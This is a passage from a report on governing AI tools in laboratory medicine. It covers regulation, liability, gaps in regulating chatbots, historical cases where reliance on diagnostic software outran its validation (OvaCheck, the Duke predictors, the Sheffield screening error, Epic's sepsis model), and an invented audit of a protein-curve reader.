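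In Europe, manufacturers object mainly to duplicate requirements. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the device regulations are already rigorous and that adding the AI Act brings complexity and delay without raising the standard. The group wanted a single procedure under the device regulations and had the Parliament's support, but the member states' position prevailed in May.

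The complaint about delay is reasonable, but the claim that the AI Act adds nothing is doubtful. MDCG points out that the device regulations do not explicitly address AI-specific risks. It also notes that manufacturers can combine the documents for both laws in one file and one quality system, so the extra work should be much less than a second approval would require. By contrast, BioMed Alliance, which represents European medical and research societies, warns that parts of the proposed IVDR revision could lower safety standards and weaken the requirements for clinical evidence.

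It would be sensible to base the requirements on the consequences of the tool's errors, and much less on who built it. A tool built in-house that only suggests a second look at a curve needs little more than the laboratory's own validation. One that releases curves without anyone reading them should face outside review, whether a company or the hospital's own data scientists built it.

### Who answers for what

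Suppose the laboratory's approved reader misses a small IgA M-protein in the man's curve, and a technologist confirms the result as normal after two seconds. The man's doctor looks for another cause of the back pain, and six months later the man has kidney failure from myeloma.

| Who | Responsible for | What matters in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Performance as claimed, known weaknesses, notice of changes | Whether the instructions disclosed a low sensitivity for IgA |
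| Laboratory director | Choice of tool, validation, staffing, monitoring | Whether the validation included small IgA M-proteins, and whether staff had time to read |
| Reviewing technologist | A careful reading within the time and training provided | Whether the spike was visible and the technologist could hold the report |
| Clinician | Judging the result against the patient's condition | Whether the symptoms called for more tests despite a normal curve |
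| Patient-facing company | Its explanations and the claims it makes for them | Whether its chatbot told the man that he had nothing to worry about |

A two-second reading by a technologist usually points to understaffing, but the technologist is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the result. Under CLIA, the laboratory director can delegate tasks but remains responsible for making sure people do them properly. The clinician's share of responsibility depends partly on what the report contained. A clinician who doesn't know that software made the first reading, or that it often misses IgA, has less reason to question a normal result.

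CAP told a US House subcommittee in February that "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses", as CAP Today (2026) reports. This description fits the University of Texas Medical Branch, where pathologists examine every slide themselves. With auto-release, nobody judges the individual result, so responsibility lies with whoever approved the release criteria. The laboratory should record that person's name.

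Courts have had little opportunity to decide how these parties share liability. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* notes that existing legal frameworks were not designed for systems that adapt to data. In the United States, a patient usually has to show that a professional fell below the accepted standard of care, and no such standard yet exists for checking an AI reading. A laboratory could be criticized for ignoring a correct alert or for accepting a wrong one.

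A new EU product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove a defect, a court can presume one. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes those who develop a product for their own use, so it may apply to hospitals that build their own AI systems as well as to companies.

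A laboratory can remove some of the uncertainty itself. It can list on one page who approved the tool, who checks the monitoring results, who can stop auto-release at night and who will inform doctors about wrong reports. The contract can require the developer to give notice of changes, disclose known weaknesses and help investigate errors. It should also state who pays for re-reading past results if an update is faulty, since this could be the largest expense.

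### Tools that fall between the rules

Some tools use laboratory results but run outside the laboratory. A hospital's IT department might operate a model that predicts sepsis from blood counts without the laboratory's involvement. CLIA regulates laboratories, so its inspectors may never look at the model. If the laboratory changes a reagent and the results shift slightly, the people running the model may not hear about it. The laboratory should at least keep a list of the models that use its results and warn their owners before it changes a method.

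The rules leave a larger gap for general chatbots. If the man uploads a photo of his report to a chatbot that its maker describes as a general assistant, the chatbot will probably fall outside medical device rules in both the United States and Europe, because the maker hasn't stated a medical purpose. CLIA doesn't apply, because the company isn't a laboratory. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers his hospital but generally doesn't cover a consumer app he chooses to give his results to.

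In Europe, a company that offers a chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system. Orrick notes that the EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that run on a model from the same company, which would include many of the best-known chatbots. But no one has to show how often a chatbot interprets a protein curve correctly. ADLM's position statement does not cover generative AI or whether to tell patients that AI contributed to a decision about them.

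The present rules can put a company at a disadvantage for being open about its product's medical purpose. Labplus, the Polish company whose system recommends a next step to patients, has certified it as a medical device. A general chatbot might give a patient the same recommendation without a certificate, because its maker never said it was for that purpose. Quest's and Labcorp's services fall somewhere in between, because a regulator would consider their advertising as well as their warnings that they do not diagnose.

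Lawmakers could close the gap by regulating chatbots based on what they regularly do, whatever their makers call them. Such a rule would be hard to write because almost any general chatbot can answer a question about a blood test. Banning those answers would also take away explanations that help people. A more limited rule could require companies with many users to test their chatbots on a standard set of laboratory reports and publish the error rates.

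Until something like this exists, the laboratory cannot control what a chatbot tells the man, only the report he uploads. It can print the unit and reference interval next to every result, add a specialist's comment on the spike in his curve, and include a phone number for questions, so that he can ask someone who is responsible for the answer.

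## Judging whether reliance has outrun validation

A laboratory over-relies on a tool when people depend on it for more samples, more patients or more consequential decisions than its tests covered. This can happen even if the tool meets every legal requirement. Unlike automation bias, which is a tendency of individual readers, over-reliance concerns the whole institution, so it can exist even if every reader is careful. It can also exist when the tool hasn't made any mistakes yet, because the laboratory has no evidence that the tool will continue to avoid them.

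### How a laboratory gets there without deciding to

Suppose a laboratory buys a tool to check protein curves that a specialist has already read. After a few months, staff notice that the tool is nearly always right. Someone moves its answer to the top of the screen to save a click, so specialists see it before they read the curve. During a busy winter, they start approving curves the tool hasn't flagged in batches. A new clinic begins sending samples from patients unlike those in the validation. When a specialist retires, the manager doesn't replace her because the others are keeping up. Two years later, someone proposes auto-release, and the change seems minor because hardly anyone still reads the unflagged curves.

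Nobody in this laboratory decided to trust the tool with curves that no person had read. Each step was reasonable by itself, and a procedure for controlling software changes would have missed most of them because they didn't involve the software. The retirement may be the hardest step to reverse, because without enough people who can read curves, the laboratory will find it difficult to stop using the tool even if it has good evidence of a fault.

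Four past cases show how reliance can outrun validation and who notices when it does. The ovarian-cancer test, the Duke University predictors and the Epic sepsis model were all models trained on data. The Sheffield screening program was ordinary software, so over-reliance can happen without AI.

### An ovarian-cancer test that may have detected the running order

Doctors find more than 80% of ovarian cancers late, when about 35% of patients survive five years, compared with over 90% of those whose cancer is still confined to the ovary. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002), who give these figures, tried to find the disease earlier with a blood test. A mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass and charge, recorded the signal at 15,200 positions for each sample. An algorithm then searched these positions for a small set that distinguished 50 women with cancer from 50 without, and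 selected five. When the researchers tried this pattern on 116 new samples with the diagnoses hidden, it identified all 50 cancers and wrongly flagged three of the other 66.

The researchers put their data online, which allowed outsiders to find the fault. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, argue that the way staff processed the samples could have caused the difference between the cancer and healthy samples. Some samples in the original study had clearly not been run in random order. In a later data set from the same researchers, 18 random positions separated cancer from non-cancer almost perfectly, which is hard to explain if only a few proteins carry the signal. In another, all the healthy samples ran before all the cancer samples, and a machine breakdown mainly affected the later ones.

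Hiding the diagnoses doesn't protect against this. If the cancer samples in both the training and test sets were run at different times from the healthy ones, a model that picks up changes in the instrument will pass the test. The original group disputed the criticism, saying it had planned the running order in one of the later experiments. But the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report from a US advisory body, concludes that the published model relied on artefacts rather than relevant biological signals.

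Even a sound result wouldn't have justified screening all women. In the test, 43% of the samples came from women with cancer, so 94% of the positive results were correct. If one woman in 2,500 had the disease, a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity would produce about 125 false positives for each cancer it found. The Institute of Medicine cites simulations that support this conclusion. Petricoin and colleagues had reasonably asked only for a larger study in the population.

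Commercial plans moved faster. Correlogic, which had supplied the study's software, licensed a test called OvaCheck to the laboratory companies Quest and LabCorp. OvaCheck used different instruments and sample handling, so even a flawless 2002 study wouldn't have validated it. The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck* reports that Correlogic planned a nationwide US launch as early as 2003. In March 2004, FDA questioned the legal basis for offering the test (*Letter to Laboratory Corporation of America*, 2004). That July, it told Correlogic that the software was a medical device and needed approval before sale (*Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc*, 2004). Correlogic then abandoned the launch.

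The regulator objected that the software lacked the approval needed to establish that it was safe and effective. This let the regulator stop the test without first working out what was wrong with it. According to the Institute of Medicine, OvaCheck did not reach clinical use, so this was a near miss. Correlogic later looked for a European distributor for a narrower use, estimating whether a mass that doctors had already found was malignant.

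### The Duke predictors

Researchers at Duke University used cancer cells grown in the laboratory to develop models that predicted from a tumour's gene activity whether a chemotherapy drug would work. Doctors then used the predictions to guide treatment in one breast-cancer trial and two lung-cancer trials, which had enrolled 56, 47 and 24 patients by July 2010, according to the Institute of Medicine.

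The trials relied on these predictors for much more than the researchers had tested. The researchers reported testing the cisplatin predictor on ovarian cancer cells and ovarian tumours, but the first trial to use it treated patients with lung cancer. They seem to have tested the pemetrexed predictor only once before its trial, on 17 lung-cancer cell lines and no patients' tumours. They appear to have published nothing about a predictor for vinorelbine. Anil Potti, one of the lead researchers, wrote in a March 2008 grant application that it was probably premature to sort patients with the pemetrexed predictor, but a trial that did so had been listed as open since October 2007.

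The researchers also used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours, so their results didn't describe one fixed test. A laboratory that changes its threshold after validation creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two of the statisticians who had examined the ovarian data, looked into the predictors because colleagues at their hospital wanted to use them. According to the National Academies, they first sent questions to Duke on 8 November 2006, before any of the three trials had started. They found gene lists that were off by one row and a figure with the labels for sensitive and resistant cells reversed. A model trained on reversed labels would recommend a drug to the patients least likely to benefit.

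Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after the US National Cancer Institute raised concerns. It restarted them in February 2010 and suspended them again that July, more than three and a half years after the first questions. All three trials ended early. The patients had agreed to trials based on evidence that didn't hold up, though the number enrolled doesn't show how many received worse treatment because of the predictors.

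Much of the delay occurred because people relied on checks that someone else was supposed to have made. Duke's scientific review committee apparently trusted the journals that had published the papers. The trials ran through a genomics institute, outside the cancer centre's usual supervision, and the committee that monitored them wasn't fully independent of the researchers. Duke later contacted 162 co-authors on 40 of Potti's papers, none of whom had previously asked for a correction.

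Another model from the same researchers did less damage. The National Cancer Institute was worried that differences between laboratory batches might affect the model's predictions, so it allowed a trial only if they stayed hidden and didn't direct treatment. When the institute later obtained the data and code, it found the model unstable, but no patient in the trial had been treated according to its predictions. The arrangement was close to silent running, and it is the best evidence in the Duke case that a cautious first stage is worthwhile.

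The journals retracted the main papers. The Institute of Medicine recommended finalizing every part of a test, including its threshold, before validation, and keeping development samples separate from validation samples. It also recommended that researchers make their data and code available, which would save external statisticians from spending months reconstructing what a team had done.

### The date error in Sheffield

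The program that failed at Sheffield's Northern General Hospital was ordinary software, written in 1988 by two people connected with the laboratory. It used a pregnant woman's age to estimate her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, then adjusted the estimate for her blood results. On 1 January 2000 the millennium bug, a fault in how older software handled dates, made it miscalculate women's ages.

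An invented example shows why this mattered. Suppose a woman of 40 has an age-related risk of 1 in 100, and her blood results double it to about 1 in 50. If the software treats her as much younger, with an age-related risk of 1 in 1,000, the same blood results give about 1 in 500. Most centres offered a diagnostic test when the risk was above a limit between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, so the software would wrongly classify her as low-risk.

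In *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, Chozos uses the official inquiry to reconstruct what happened next. A senior nurse at another hospital noticed within two weeks that too few high-risk results were coming back. She phoned the laboratory at least three times in January, once about an older woman whose age alone should have made her high-risk. The person who took that call asked a colleague who had tested the software for the date change. The colleague said the testing had gone well, and nobody recorded the complaint.

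A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern repeatedly in the spring and eventually put it in writing. Staff had not carried out an audit requested in April. On 17 May, a technician corrected two women's dates of birth and saw that their calculated risks didn't change, which was in effect an accidental stress test of the program. When the man who maintained the program finally looked at it, he found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

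By then the software had labelled 158 high-risk pregnancies as low-risk. Chozos reports that two of these women had babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports different figures of 150 women, four births and two abortions. The error took away the women's chance to decide early, though some of these births might have happened even with correct results, because the screening doesn't detect every case and women make different choices.

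Counting high-risk results could have exposed the fault in January. The Independent reports that about 4,000 women were tested during the 20 weeks, or 200 a week. If 5% normally came out as high-risk (an assumed figure), the laboratory would expect 20 such results in two weeks. The 158 missing results average about 16 every two weeks, so it would have seen only about four, a shortfall that chance alone would very rarely produce.

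The laboratory had tested the program for the new year, but staff treated a general assurance about that testing as stronger evidence than repeated reports from people who saw the results. The inquiry blamed past success for "a degree of overconfidence in the processes used and the software". The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reports that no other British hospital used the system for this purpose, so nobody elsewhere was likely to find the fault. A laboratory that builds its own AI reader likewise can't count on other users to find faults in it.

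The hospital contacted the women again and apologised. An outside check caught a later mistake in Norfolk. The Great Yarmouth Mercury reports that a national quality service, which reviewed screening laboratories every six months, found that a hospital had entered wrong information in 2009. The hospital rechecked 2,247 tests. English guidance, *Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome screening*, now also asks maternity services whether they check that results arrive within three working days. That check would catch a missing report but not the Sheffield errors, because those reports arrived and looked normal.

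### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells software for patients' records, has a machine-learning model that alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis. Halamka and Cerrato report in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* that the company gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. An outside validation in 2021 found performance well below that range. Hospitals that had relied on the company's figures could not have known this unless they had tested the model on their own patients.

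It is hard to tell how many patients were worse off. Staff watch for sepsis with or without an alert, so the system's failure to send one does harm only if they wait for it or take its absence as reassurance. False alarms also take up staff attention, and any resulting harm doesn't appear in patients' records.

Halamka and Cerrato also describe an experiment by the news site STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is sometimes confused with the findings about Epic's product, but the team built its own sepsis model from intensive-care records of 2008 to 2010. The model's AUC fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 by the end of 2015, partly because the hospital had changed its diagnosis coding system. One response to such problems was the Coalition for Health AI, a group from universities, industry and government that set out to develop standards for these tools.

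The people receiving the results noticed the problem in Sheffield, while mainly outsiders with access to data noticed it in the other three cases. The people who ran each system had the best access to it, but they also had reasons to believe it worked.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The AI label feedback loop that the Mayo Clinic group reported in 2026 is a laboratory example of reliance outrunning validation, because part of the evidence for relying on the new model was the old model's output. The outcome was better than in the earlier cases because the laboratory found the problem itself and published it.

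The number of published incidents would be a poor measure of how common over-reliance is. Wrong results that are released automatically can go unnoticed, and laboratories have little incentive to publish the ones they find. According to *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, many healthcare AI tools also run outside laboratory governance, so the tools' errors might never enter laboratory records.

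In a review of research up to August 2026, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad found that the evidence for many applications still comes mainly from past data or from tests by their own developers, and that evaluations in live use are less common. Many of these tools may work well, but a laboratory that adopts one based only on its publications is in much the same position as the hospitals that trusted Epic's figures.

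### An audit of reliance

A laboratory can look for over-reliance by comparing how it uses the system now with what its validation evidence covers. The first three comparisons below use records the laboratory should already have, and the fourth requires testing the staff.

| What happens now | What to compare it with | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The samples, patients and decisions that the tool affects | The written intended use | A month of results, and staff on every shift |
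| The version, threshold and instruments in use | Those in the validation report | Version records |
| What happens to a result if the tool is wrong | The level of autonomy that the evidence supports | The route of several real results |
| The share of the tool's errors that staff catch | The share that the laboratory assumes they catch | Seeded errors |

Comparing the cisplatin predictor's validation with its intended use would have stopped the Duke lung trials, because nobody had tested the predictor on lung tumours. This comparison depends on knowing what staff actually do. A written procedure may still describe a careful review that staff stopped doing a year ago, so the auditor should sit with the people who release results and watch them work.

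Checking the version is mostly clerical, but a mismatch can invalidate the rest of the evidence. If the tool has changed and nobody has retested it, the sensitivity in the validation report describes a product the laboratory no longer uses. OvaCheck would have failed this check if anyone had tried to justify it with the 2002 study.

To compare the evidence for a tool with the autonomy it has been given, the auditor can follow a few results from the instrument to the patient's record and ask at each step who would stop a wrong one. If nobody would stop it before it reaches the doctor, the tool is on auto-release, even if the written procedure describes it differently. The auditor should also ask whether the laboratory could cope if the tool stopped working tomorrow. If it couldn't, it depends on the tool more than the tool's intended use suggests.

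Laboratories can easily overestimate how well people catch errors. Nurses and midwives noticed the fault at the Sheffield laboratory, but their warnings had no effect for months. A laboratory should therefore measure both how often people notice errors and how often this leads to a corrected result.

A yearly audit is probably enough for a stable tool, with an extra one before the laboratory gives the tool more autonomy or cuts the staff who read results. Someone other than the tool's manager should do the audit. If any comparison fails, the laboratory can run the missing test or go back to using the tool only as tested.

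### From overread to auto-release: an invented laboratory

A hypothetical hospital laboratory reads 40,000 protein curves a year, of which 2,000 contain an M-protein. Specialists working alone find 90% of these and miss 200. In January 2025 the laboratory adds an AI tool to recheck the curves. In validation, the tool found 111 of 120 confirmed M-proteins, or 92.5%. In its first year of use, it finds 185 of the 200 that specialists missed.

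By late 2026 the manager wants to auto-release every curve the tool doesn't mark. She correctly points out that the tool and the staff agree on 99% of curves, that no doctor has complained, and that the tool finds more M-proteins than a specialist does.

The audit shows that specialists now see the tool's answer before they read a curve, which the intended use doesn't allow, so their agreement with the tool is weak evidence that it is right. The supplier has replaced the validated version, and staff have raised the threshold for marking a curve to reduce false alarms. About 30% of the curves come from a second instrument that the validation didn't include. When the auditor seeds the routine work with 30 curves containing M-proteins that the tool misses, specialists catch only 12, or 40%. The manager assumes they catch 90%, as they did when they read curves without seeing the tool's answer.

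The table shows how many M-proteins each arrangement would miss in a year, assuming that staff follow up every marked curve and that the current version is as sensitive as the validated one.

| Arrangement | M-proteins missed, of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 200 |
| Specialist first, then overread | 15 |
| Tool's answer visible, as the manager imagines it | 15 |
| Tool's answer visible, as measured | 90 |
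| Auto-release of unmarked curves | 150 |

Auto-release would miss fewer M-proteins than a specialist working alone, as the manager says, but the laboratory's specialists no longer work alone. Auto-release would also miss ten times as many as the original overread. The measured catch rate weakens the case for keeping the present arrangement too, since it already misses about 90 and has lost much of the benefit of the overread without anyone noticing. That figure is uncertain because 12 out of 30 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 25% to 58%.

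The figure of 15 is probably optimistic too, because people and software tend to miss the same faint spikes. All the tool's numbers come from the old version and threshold, so the true figure for auto-release could be much better or worse than 150.

Before the laboratory considers auto-release, it needs to know the sensitivity of the tool's current version, at the current threshold, on each instrument. It also needs to know which M-proteins the tool misses, because missing 150 tiny ones in people without symptoms would do much less harm than missing 20 large ones. It should also run a drill to see whether the remaining staff could read all 160 or so curves on a working day without the tool.

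Checking random unmarked curves would produce this evidence slowly, because 300 of them would contain only about one missed M-protein. But if specialists go back to reading curves without seeing the tool's answer, they can collect 300 new confirmed cases in about two months. The specialist and the tool will still both miss some cases, so the laboratory should add follow-up tests on curves from patients whose symptoms suggest myeloma.

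In the meantime, the laboratory should hide the tool's answer again and leave auto-release off. If the new results are good, it could start auto-release with curves that come from the tested instrument, that the tool rates as normal with very high confidence, and that belong to patients with no earlier or suspected M-protein. That would save less time than the manager hoped, but it would match what the laboratory had tested.

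### The harm from waiting

Waiting for more evidence can harm patients. If the invented laboratory had delayed its overread by a year to collect a larger validation set, it would have missed 185 M-proteins, or about 15 a month. Most of those patients would probably have been unharmed, but some might have had myeloma. Real tools catch human errors too, as the Mayo Clinic's overread of kidney stones did. Anyone who calls for a delay should estimate the harm it would do to patients, just as anyone who wants to go ahead should estimate the tool's errors.

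Staged use avoids much of this conflict because the uses that benefit patients most immediately don't always need the most evidence. An overread can start after a modest validation, while auto-release, which mainly saves staff time, needs far stronger evidence. In the example, the laboratory forgoes some savings in staff time during the two months it waits for that evidence, but patients still benefit from the overread.

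The argument is weaker where a laboratory has too few staff to read curves promptly. If curves wait three weeks, a patient with myeloma may be worse off with a careful reading next month than with a fairly good automatic one today. The laboratory could have the tool put suspicious curves at the top of the list, so that the patients most likely to need treatment wait less and a person still reads every curve. If that isn't enough, the laboratory might release the lowest-risk curves automatically for a fixed period and have someone read them later.

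Such an arrangement needs an end date, because an emergency measure that causes no obvious problems can easily become permanent. A lack of incidents calls for the same caution at every stage. For example, six months of overreading without an incident is weak evidence for auto-release if a specialist was correcting the tool's mistakes throughout. The laboratory has to count those corrections before it removes the specialist.
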